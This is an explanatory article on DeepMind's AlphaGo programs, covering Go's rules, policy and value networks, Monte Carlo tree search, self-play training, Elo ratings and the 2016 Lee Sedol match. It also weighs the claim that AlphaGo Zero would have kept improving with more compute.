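# AlphaGo's self-play training and the claim that it could have kept improving with more compute

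## Go, the AlphaGo programs and the claim about compute

AlphaGo is a series of computer programs that play the board game Go, written by DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In March 2016 one of them beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in 2017 only by playing against itself, and became far stronger than the program that had beaten Lee. DeepMind ended the longest AlphaGo Zero training run after about 40 days, while the program's rating was still rising. People often cite that run as a case where an AI system would have kept improving with more compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train a program or choose its moves.

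### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and Black goes first. Stones do not move once placed, but they can be captured. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. Connected stones of one colour share their liberties, and a player who fills an enemy group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board. The game normally ends after two passes in a row. Each side then counts its territory, the empty points that its stones alone surround, and subtracts the stones it has lost. White receives extra points, called komi, because moving first is an advantage. The American Go Association's *AGA Concise Rules of Go* (1991) set komi at 7.5, and DeepMind used the same figure. The half point prevents a draw. When players differ in strength, the weaker one can take Black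 and place two to nine handicap stones before White's first move. The number of stones needed to make the game even is a rough measure of the difference in strength.

Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups will survive. A group needs two separate holes, called "eyes", to be safe, because the opponent would then have to fill both at once to capture it. Human players usually stop before every doomed group has been captured and agree on which ones are dead. A computer needs a rule that doesn't rely on agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone left on the board as alive. DeepMind scored the evaluation games by Chinese rules, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced the program.

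### Why a computer cannot search the whole game

Go involves no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. In principle, a computer could find that result by following every sequence of moves to the end of the game. The number of sequences is roughly the number of legal moves per turn raised to the power of the number of turns. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns for chess, and about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns for Go. That works out to roughly 10^123 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

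Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so there are fewer positions than sequences, but the number is still enormous. The American Go Association (2016) put the number of possible positions on a full-sized board at more than 10^90 times the number of atoms in the universe, which it took to be 10^80.

Any practical program has to reduce this tree. It can consider only a few moves in each position, which makes the tree narrower, and it can stop well before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead, which makes the tree shallower. As a result, nobody can check the program's play against perfect play, except in positions simple enough to work out in full. Perfect play does exist, though, and it limits how far any Go program can improve, however much compute it has.

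### Policy, value, search and self-play

The AlphaGo programs make both cuts with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose internal numbers are adjusted gradually during training. A network's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible moves in a position. Its value is its estimate of who will win from there, which the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) describes as "the probability of winning from any given position". In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a sabbatical project, says that strong human players have something like both. They notice a few candidate moves at a glance, and they often know that a game is lost dozens of moves before it ends.

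Monte Carlo tree search combines the policy and value estimates. The program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one it follows the tree of moves it has already examined, favouring moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into its record for every move along the path. Promising lines therefore get a growing share of the simulations. At the end the program generally plays the move it has visited most. It can also skip the search and play the move the policy rates highest, which researchers call playing with the raw network.

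In self-play the program plays both sides and trains on the resulting games. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the outcomes of its own actions instead of copying examples. The search keeps the process from being circular, because a network combined with search usually finds better moves than the same network alone. Training then adjusts the network towards the moves selected by the search and towards predicting the winner correctly, and the next round of search starts from a better network. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own announcement, described a cycle in which each round makes the program slightly stronger and its games slightly better to learn from.

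More compute always produces more self-play games, but playing more games does not necessarily make the program stronger. Endless improvement seems plausible because the rules of Go determine the winner of every game correctly, so the program needs no teacher. However, where the search can no longer find a better move than the network's first choice, the network can learn nothing more from the search's moves.

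In a three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move. At 200 moves a game, that is more than a trillion simulations. According to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, DeepMind's later AlphaZero used thousands of TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) over several days, Facebook's ELF OpenGo used two thousand graphics processors for more than a week, and the volunteer project Leela Zero used over a year of donated computer time. Jang told Dwarkesh that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars.

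The compute used for training and the compute used for playing can change in opposite directions. The program that beat Lee Sedol played on 48 TPUs across many machines, while AlphaGo Zero was much stronger and played on four TPUs in a single machine. The claim that AlphaGo Zero could have kept improving with more compute is about the compute used for training.

### How Elo ratings work

Progress in training needs a yardstick, and DeepMind used Elo ratings, which began in chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

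expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a score of 1 means winning every game. Players with equal ratings have d = 0 and an expected score of one half.

DeepMind rated the AlphaGo Zero of the 40-day run at 5,185 and its predecessor AlphaGo Master at 4,858. The difference is 327 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.8175, 10 to the power of −0.8175 is about 0.152, and 1/1.152 is about 0.87, so the formula predicts 87 wins in 100 games. When the two programs played a 100-game match, AlphaGo Zero won 89. That is good agreement, especially since the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed each side two hours. (Both AlphaGo papers print the formula with the constant e in place of 10. The winning chances they quote, 75% for a gap of 200 points and 79% for 230, fit the version with 10.)

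Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 5,185 can't be interpreted until the scale is tied to known players. Silver and colleagues tied it by including results against human professionals, because ratings from self-play alone are "unrealistically high". A program that trains against itself can become very good at beating its recent versions without improving as much against other players. Elo also measures how often a player wins, not how well it plays in an absolute sense. A 100-point lead over an opponent means an expected score of 64% whether both players are beginners or close to perfect.

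### The versions

DeepMind named its programs after their opponents or their online accounts, and popular descriptions often conflate them. The table lists AlphaGo Zero twice because DeepMind trained it twice from scratch, the second time with a larger network.

| Program | Date | Human games in training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Yes | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
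| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Early 2017 | Yes, as a starting point | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | October 2017 | None | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | October 2017 | None | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | None | Learned chess, shogi and Go; beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero at Go |

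AlphaGo Master had the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it kept some handcrafted board features that AlphaGo Zero did without. AlphaZero is the general form of the method. Silver (2017) trained it with the same objective as AlphaGo Zero, counting a draw as zero to handle chess, and changed several other details. Evidence from AlphaZero therefore applies to the method, but only indirectly to how the 40-day run would have continued.

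### The claim in two parts

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, made both parts of the claim at Google's Go North conference in Toronto in November 2017. "We never actually found the limit," he said of how good the program could get, explaining, "We needed the computers for something else." Futurism's *DeepMind "Never Found the Limit" of AlphaGo Zero's Intelligence* reported the remark and concluded that the program could have gone even further. The American Go Association, relaying a TechCrunch report, added that Hassabis left open the possibility of restarting AlphaGo Zero some day to find out, though the main benefit might be new moves for human players to study.

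When Hassabis spoke of "this version of AlphaGo", he meant AlphaGo Zero. Many people who repeat the phrase out of context take it to mean the program that played Lee Sedol. That program also learned partly from self-play, but it started from human games and followed a different training procedure, so a rising performance curve for AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence that the earlier program would have kept improving.

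The remark is also weaker than the conclusion Futurism drew from it. Not having found a limit means that DeepMind stopped before it saw a plateau, a stretch of training in which further compute brings no measurable gain. Whether a plateau lay two days ahead or two years ahead is a separate matter. So it helps to take the claim apart:

(a) AlphaGo Zero's strength would have gone on rising with more compute.

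(b) DeepMind ended the training because of money, people and priorities, and not because the method had run out.

Part (a) is a prediction about a run that never took place. The modest version is that another few weeks would have added some rating points, but people who cite the case usually mean the bolder one, that improvement would have continued for as long as the compute did. "More compute" could mean more days with the same network, a larger network, or more simulations per move. Comparing DeepMind's two AlphaGo Zero runs doesn't separate the effects of the first two, because the longer run lasted about thirteen times as long and also used a network with twice as many blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up most of it. A program may also get stronger against its own earlier versions while keeping weaknesses that a different opponent could exploit.

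Part (b) is a claim about motives, and the evidence for it is mostly statements by the people involved. It could be true even if (a) were false, since a company can move its computers to another project without knowing that the current one is about to stall. The economic and technical reasons are not fully separate, because deciding whether the machines are worth more elsewhere requires estimating how much further training would improve play at Go, and that depends on how steeply the curve was rising on day 40.

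## How the 2016 AlphaGo learned, and its match with Lee Sedol

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol learned first from human games and then from self-play. Its training had separate stages, each producing a network for a particular job, and only some of those networks learned from self-play. The program improved a great deal in the months before the match, but for several reasons.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

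David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, described the earlier state of computer Go in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Around 2000, a nine-year-old gave the strongest program in the world nine free moves and still won. Programs improved quickly after 2006, when Rémi Coulom developed Monte Carlo tree search for Go. Those programs had no network to estimate the value of a position. Instead, they played it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves, called rollouts, and averaged the results. Although this method gets more accurate as the computer runs more simulations, Silver said the programs plateaued at the level of good amateurs, however much effort people put in.

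DeepMind began with the narrower problem of whether a neural network could pick a good move from the pattern of stones alone, without search. The team bet on whether such a network could beat a player of dan rank, the level of a strong amateur. A new colleague of that strength played the network and lost. Silver told the podcast that from then on he thought reaching world-champion level was inevitable, and DeepMind put more people on the project.

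### Stage one: copying human moves

The January 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues describes the version that beat Fan Hui. Its first policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players. The data consisted of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. DeepMind set aside a million positions for testing and multiplied the rest by eight, using every rotation and reflection of the board.

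Training showed the network a small batch of positions at a time and adjusted its internal numbers, or weights, to make the human's move more probable:

change in weights ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights)

Here s is the position, a is the move the human chose, and p(a|s) is the probability the network gave that move. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs (graphics processors).

People also gave the network some knowledge of Go directly. Its input was a stack of 48 grids, each the size of the board. Only a few of them recorded where the stones were. Others recorded how many liberties each group had, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a chase that can run diagonally across the whole board.

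The best network picked the human's move in 57.0% of the test positions. The figure was 55.7% with only the board and recent moves as input, so the extra grids helped a little. The best result from any other research group was 44.4%.

But better prediction didn't always make a better program. The network with 57.0% accuracy was larger than the one DeepMind used in the match against Fan Hui, which had 55.4% accuracy, and it averaged its outputs over all eight orientations of the board. Without search, it won 69% of its games against the match network. When each network guided a search, it won only 5%. It took 55.3 milliseconds to evaluate a position, compared with 4.8 for the match network, so it examined far fewer positions in the same time.

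DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy to play the rollouts, using 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It matched human moves only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network.

Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that starting from human games was an "expedient step" that let the team study what networks could learn before adding reinforcement learning. In an online question session in October 2017, he said that DeepMind's first attempts to learn entirely from self-play had been "quite unstable"; later attempts led to AlphaGo Zero.

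### Stage two: improving the policy by self-play

The second policy network started as a copy of the first, then played games against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind added the current version to a pool of opponents every 500 rounds of training and drew each opponent from the pool at random, so that the network wouldn't become good only at beating its latest version.

Each game produced one number, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The adjustment was the same as before, multiplied by z:

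change in weights ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂(weights)

After a win, training made every move the network had played more probable, as if an expert had chosen it, and after a loss it made every move less probable. Researchers call this a policy gradient method. It is crude because it penalises the good moves in a lost game along with the blunders. It still works on average because, over many games, good moves appear more often in wins than in losses. DeepMind later ran the training a second time, subtracting the value network's predicted result from the actual result, z, so that winning from an already won position counted for little. Silver and colleagues report that this helped slightly.

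The whole stage took one day on 50 GPUs and consisted of 10,000 rounds of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it had started from, a lead of about 240 Elo points. Without running any simulations, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human data had won 11% against Pachi.

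In these games, each side drew its moves from the network's probabilities, without any search. The network could therefore learn only from the final result, not from better moves that a search had found. AlphaGo Zero later used search during training.

### Stage three: predicting the winner

DeepMind first tried training the value network on complete human games, but the network predicted poorly on new games. Consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone, yet all of them have the same final result. A network can therefore do well in training by memorising the results of particular games instead of learning to evaluate positions. The mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

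Self-play solved this by providing a practically unlimited supply of unrelated games. DeepMind generated more than 30 million of them and took one position from each. The procedure for a single game was as follows:

1. The program picked a random move number between 1 and 450.
2. The human-trained policy network played both sides until just before that move.
3. The program made one legal move completely at random.
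4. The self-play policy network played both sides from there to the end.
5. The position after the random move, together with the final result, became one training example.

The first three steps produced varied positions, some of them odd. In the fourth, the strongest policy available played each game to the end to determine the result. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the network's error was nearly the same on the training data (0.226) as on new positions (0.234), so it was no longer just memorising games.

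Thirty million is slightly more than the 29 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its 40-day run. The number of self-play games is a poor measure of compute, because games without search take little compute, while AlphaGo Zero ran a search for every move.

Silver and colleagues compared the value network's judgments of positions with the average results of having the self-play policy finish the game many times. The value network was nearly as accurate and used 15,000 times less computation.

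### Stage four: the search

During play, AlphaGo used all this in a Monte Carlo tree search. From each position already in the tree, a simulation followed the move with the highest total of two quantities. One was Q, the average result of earlier simulations through that move, on a scale from −1 to +1. The other was a bonus for moves worth exploring:

bonus = c × P × √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + visits to this move)

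P is the probability that the policy network assigned to the move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position. A move with P = 30% and 30 visits has a bonus of 5 × 0.3 × 10 / 31, or about 0.48. A move with P = 0.1% and no visits has a bonus of only 0.05, so the search normally won't try it. If that move still has no visits after the search has made 10,000, its bonus will have risen to 0.5. The search does eventually try moves with a low P, but it can take a long time.

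When a simulation went beyond the tree AlphaGo had already built, AlphaGo evaluated the new position in two ways. The value network estimated the outcome, and the fast rollout policy played the game to the end. AlphaGo then averaged the two results with equal weight. For example, if the value network gave +0.4 and the rollout ended in a loss (−1), the combined evaluation was (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3.

Running on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs at five seconds per move. It also won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, the strongest of them, after giving it four handicap stones. For the match with Fan Hui, DeepMind spread the search over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. This distributed version won 77% of games against the single-machine version.

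### Where self-play made a difference

When DeepMind built AlphaGo's search, it could use either the human-trained policy network or the self-play one. AlphaGo played better with the human-trained network guiding its search, even though the self-play network had beaten that network in more than four games out of five. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because strong human players choose a variety of promising moves, so a network trained to copy them spreads its probability over several. Reinforcement learning rewards a network for settling on the single best move, which suits a player without search but gives a search fewer alternatives to check.

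The value network, however, worked better when trained on games played by the self-play policy than on games played by the policy trained to imitate human players. AlphaGo therefore used the imitation policy in its search, and the self-play policy only to produce training data for the value network.

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, which makes it possible to estimate how much self-play contributed. All the ratings below come from games at five seconds a move, with each AlphaGo version running on a single machine.

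| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a simple pattern-based policy instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The version without the value network used nothing from self-play, since its policy network and rollout policy both came from human games. It rated 487 points above Crazy Stone. Adding the value network gained another 474 points, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without it. By this measure, about half of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs depended on a network trained by self-play, and the other half came from human examples combined with search. This split is approximate, because a value network trained more carefully on human games might have recovered some of the 474 points.

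AlphaGo also played worse with only the value network than with only rollouts, the old technique of playing games out to the end. In October 2015 it still needed rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero dropped completely.

### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, played AlphaGo from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each side had an hour plus overtime. They also played five informal games with no main time, only three 30-second overtime periods. Fan won two of these, so the score across all ten games was 8–2 in AlphaGo's favor. Fan had chosen the conditions, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

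Lee Sedol was far stronger, a 9-dan professional and the leading player of the previous decade. DeepMind had to set a date for the match before AlphaGo was good enough to beat him. Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team used its rate of progress to estimate when AlphaGo would surpass the best human players. In effect, it scheduled a public match based on that extrapolation.

AlphaGo Lee was similar in most respects to the version that had beaten Fan. Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, list the main differences:

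- **Training data:** The value network learned from fast games played by the complete AlphaGo, including its search, instead of games between policy networks. DeepMind repeated this several times.
- **Network size:** The policy and value networks were larger, with 256 filters (pattern detectors) in each layer, where the network used against Fan had 192.
- **Length of training:** Both networks trained for more steps.
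- **Hardware:** TPUs replaced the GPUs, so AlphaGo could evaluate positions faster.

The change in training data is the most relevant to later claims about self-play. It let the search improve the games the value network learned from. The AlphaGo Zero paper calls this an "initial step" towards its own method.

DeepMind didn't know how well its measurements would predict AlphaGo's performance against a top professional. Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer on the project, recalls "cautious optimism" in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*. AlphaGo was well ahead of every other program, but Antonoglou and his colleagues knew it had blind spots, and they saw games against the best human players as the only way to find out where it would fail.

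### The match

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games without a handicap in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that the games would follow Chinese rules and that each player would have two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. The winner would receive a million dollars, which DeepMind promised to give away if AlphaGo won. All five games ended with a resignation.

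| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

The first game was close until AlphaGo invaded an area near the end that Lee had been counting as his own.

Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. According to a textbook chapter on AlphaGo published by Manning, the commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, looked around to confirm that he had put the right move on his demonstration board. Lee thought for 12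 minutes before replying. Antonoglou told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo's developers first thought the move was an error.

It turned out to be a very good move, and Silver credits the pattern it created in the centre with winning the game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) treats the move as the signal that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. The network that proposed moves had learned to copy people, and people didn't play there. If that network gave the move a low probability, as the experts' surprise suggests, then the search chose it because the positions that followed kept scoring well. AlphaGo's evaluation, which came partly from self-play, would then have outweighed what it had learned from human examples.

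In the third game, Lee looked for a technical weakness. A ko is a position in which the players could take turns recapturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid recapturing it immediately, and the players fight over it by making threats elsewhere. Lee created a double ko, two such positions at once, knowing that earlier programs had always mishandled them. AlphaGo handled it correctly and won the game, which gave it the match.

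Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half, until Lee placed a stone in the middle of the board at move 78. Redmond called the move "really brilliant", and Hassabis said AlphaGo made a mistake on its next move. According to Antonoglou, AlphaGo evaluated Lee's move as an error and still rated itself as winning, so it didn't respond properly. Some moves later, its evaluation of its position dropped sharply. AlphaGo began to play strangely and eventually resigned.

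### Delusions

DeepMind had expected something like this. Before the match, the team found that in about one game in five AlphaGo had what they called a delusion, misreading the position for tens of moves. Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AlphaGo seemed far beyond any human when it had no delusions, and the opposite when it had one. Before the first game, everyone on the team held up fingers to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. Silver held up four, because he expected a delusion to lose AlphaGo one of the five games.

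That estimate also allowed for other results. If AlphaGo had exactly a 20% chance of losing each game, independently of the others, it would win 4–1 about 41% of the time, win 5–0 about 33% of the time, and lose the match about 6% of the time.

A misreading can persist through many thousands of simulations, and the formula for the bonus suggests one way this could happen. The search gives few simulations to a reply that the policy network considers very unlikely. If the value network also misjudges the positions after that reply, those few simulations don't reveal the problem, and the search concentrates on other moves. Averaging helps against random errors, but not against an error that the network repeats across a whole family of related positions. Silver said that the errors had several sources, including the human data, the nature of the search and the learning algorithm itself.

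The developers couldn't reliably recognise a delusion during a game. In the fifth game AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake, and Redmond compared it to the move that had lost the fourth. The team was convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging its position again. They realised only in the last few moves that its prediction of a win had been right all along. Silver concluded that designers have to trust a system once it judges better than they do, but the fourth game supports the opposite advice equally well.

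After the match, DeepMind collected positions that AlphaGo had misjudged, to measure whether later versions did better. Silver describes a set of 100 such positions in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM. AlphaZero eventually judged all 100 correctly, though its training included nothing designed for them. The number it got right grew as training went on, and when DeepMind restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same misjudgments in roughly the same order. Silver had also said in the 2017 question session that DeepMind never steered AlphaGo towards particular weaknesses.

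Silver argues that reinforcement learning corrects its own errors if it runs for long enough. If a program wrongly evaluates a position as winning, it will go on to lose, and training on that loss corrects the evaluation. Antonoglou also credited greater scale, but together with other changes. He told Sequoia Capital that DeepMind tried several remedies, and that the best was to do the same things "at a higher scale and better", with a larger network of a new kind, more self-play data and an improved algorithm. The steady progress on the 100 positions during a single training run supports Silver, since the network and the algorithm stayed the same throughout. But AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo Lee in all the ways Antonoglou listed, so its perfect final score doesn't show that AlphaGo Lee would have lost its delusions just by training for longer.

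The test also covered only positions that DeepMind had collected from known mistakes in an earlier program's games. A perfect score shows that those mistakes were gone, but a new program could have other blind spots that nobody had yet found a way to expose.

### How much AlphaGo improved in five months

Silver and colleagues later rated both versions in one tournament, at five seconds a move. The version that played Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the version that played Lee was rated 3,739. The 595-point gap gives the newer version an expected score of about 97% against the older one. The newer version still won when it gave the older one three handicap stones, although Silver warned against drawing conclusions from this about handicap games with people.

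The match result is much weaker evidence of AlphaGo's strength than those ratings. If two players were exactly equal, a given one would still win at least four games in about 19% of five-game matches. The Seoul match did provide an independent check, since Lee had played no part in AlphaGo's training and was actively looking for flaws, and AlphaGo still won four games.

Nobody can say how much of the 595-point gain came from additional self-play, because DeepMind changed the training data, network size, training length and hardware in the same five months. The hardware probably accounts for only a little of it. When Silver and colleagues increased the October version from 176 to 280 GPUs, its rating rose by just 28 points. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better networks, but larger networks, longer training and stronger self-play games all make networks better, and there are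 no separate measurements of their effects. Two ratings five months apart also don't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down by the time of the match.

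## How AlphaGo Zero learned from playing itself

AlphaGo Zero replaced the separate training stages of the 2016 program with a single loop, in which the same network guides the search and learns from it. DeepMind started the network with random weights. Silver recalled in the 2017 question session that the program at first even tried the 1-1 point, the very corner of the board.

### One network with two outputs

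AlphaGo Lee used one network for policy and another for value. AlphaGo Zero combined them, and Silver and colleagues write the combined network as a function of the position s:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The number v, between −1 and +1, is the network's estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is.

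The input is 17 grids. Eight mark the current player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and the last gives the colour to play. The network needs the history because the ko rule can forbid a move that looks legal from the stones alone, and it needs the colour because of komi. DeepMind left out the grids for liberties, captures and ladders that it had given the 2016 network, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn about these from its own games.

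Each block of the network has two main layers and adds its input to its output. The block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The three-day run used 20 blocks and the 40-day run used 40.

This design alone made a large difference. DeepMind trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the type of layers used in AlphaGo Lee with the new blocks raised the rating by more than 600 Elo points, and merging policy and value into one network added about 600 more. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately but evaluated positions more accurately. Much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Lee therefore probably came from a better network rather than the amount of self-play.

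### The search

The search was a simpler version of the one from 2016. The program ran 1,600 simulations for each training move, which took about 0.4 seconds. As before, each simulation followed the moves with the highest total of average value, Q, and exploration bonus, here called U, until it reached a new position. The network then evaluated that position once, giving both the policy's probabilities for the next moves, called priors, and a value that the program averaged into Q along the path. The program used no rollouts, so it relied on that value unless a simulation reached the end of the game, where the rules determined the result.

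The bonus has the same formula as in 2016, with P for a move's prior and N for its visits:

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves from the position) / (1 + N)

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum covers all moves b from the current position. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most visited move. DeepMind set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, so the program picked moves in proportion to their visits and the games varied. After that, DeepMind set τ close to zero, so the program always played the most visited move.

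### A worked example

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves, A, B and C. The network's policy gives them priors of 60%, 30% and 10%, and its value estimates for the resulting positions are +0.1, +0.5 and −0.2 for the player choosing the move. A has the highest prior, but B has the highest value estimate. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that c is 1 and that every simulation through a move returns the same value. In a real search, the values change as the tree gets deeper.

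The table gives Q + U for each move before each of ten simulations. An unvisited move has Q = 0. Before the first simulation, no move has been visited, so every U is also zero. In this example, the move with the highest prior wins the tie.

| Simulation | A | B | C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.173 | B |
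| 5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.224 | B |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.245 | B |
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.265 | B |
| 9 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.283 | A |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.300 | B |

The search tries A first because of A's prior. By the third simulation, A's bonus has shrunk enough for the search to try B, and B's value of +0.5 then leads the search to choose it in most of the remaining simulations. The final counts are three visits for A, seven for B and none for C, so π is 30%, 70% and 0%.

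If the value estimates are right, a player who picks moves with the network's original probabilities gets an average value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.19. Picking moves with the search's probabilities gives an average of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38. The search doubles the average, even though all its information came from the same network.

### What the network learns from a game

When a game ends, the program stores every position in it together with the search's probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss, a measure of its total error:

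loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network gave the example position a value of +0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training moves v upwards. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. In the example it is −(0.3 × log 0.6 + 0.7 × log 0.3), or about 1.00 with natural logarithms, and it would fall to 0.61 if p matched π exactly. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. This term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its training data. The penalty is mild because the constant c, which is unrelated to the c in the search, is 0.0001.

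The network converts a score for each move into a probability, and the policy term changes each score by π − p, which is −0.3 for A, +0.4 for B and −0.1 for C. One full step would change the probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 45%, 46% and 9%. In practice each step is much smaller and covers thousands of positions at once. After the full step, the network would be closer to the search result, but running the same search again with the new probabilities as priors would give B eight of the ten visits instead of seven.

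These targets are far more informative than the win-or-loss signal used in 2016. AlphaGo Zero could learn good moves even from lost games, because a search can find a good move in a losing position.

Jang told Dwarkesh that he discovered how much this matters through a mistake in his own program. For several weeks he trained his network to copy the winning side's moves in games against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. The network reached a win rate of about 50% against KataGo and then stopped improving. To explain why, Jang imagined 100 games between equal players, with one game decided by a single unusually good move. At 150 moves per side, the winners make 15,000 moves. Only that one move teaches the network anything new, and the results don't show which one it was. When he trained the network on the search's choices instead, it received a correction at every position.

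### The cycle of games, training and testing

DeepMind ran three processes at the same time. The first used the best network so far to generate self-play games in batches of 25,000. The second continually trained a network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. The third tested the newly trained version after every 1,000 training steps by playing it against the current best for 400 games, with both sides using 1,600 simulations per move. The new version took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games.

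The 55% rule was meant to keep a new version from replacing a good network by luck. A new version as strong as the old one would still win more than 220 of 400 games about 2% of the time. A score of 55% corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so a version with a smaller lead would usually fail the test. When a version failed, DeepMind continued training from the same weights, so small gains could add up until a later version passed.

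AlphaGo Zero played its games in batches of 25,000, with about 196 batches in the three-day run and 1,160 in the 40-day run. In the three-day run, the network trained for 700,000 steps on 2,048 positions each, or 1.4 billion positions in total. The games in that run lasted roughly 200 moves each and produced about a billion positions, so the network trained on each position only once or twice on average.

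To save compute, the program resigned a game when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. DeepMind adjusted the threshold so that the resigning side could have won fewer than 5% of those games, and checked this by playing one game in ten to the end.

DeepMind chose the settings for the training loop, but the learning ran without human intervention. DeepMind tuned the search using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned it again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run.

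### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's loss function and search but dropped the 55% test. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that trains continually, with each new game using its latest weights. AlphaZero also didn't use rotations and reflections of the board, which AlphaGo Zero had used to multiply its training data and vary its evaluations. Chess and shogi don't have those symmetries, and DeepMind left them out for Go as well.

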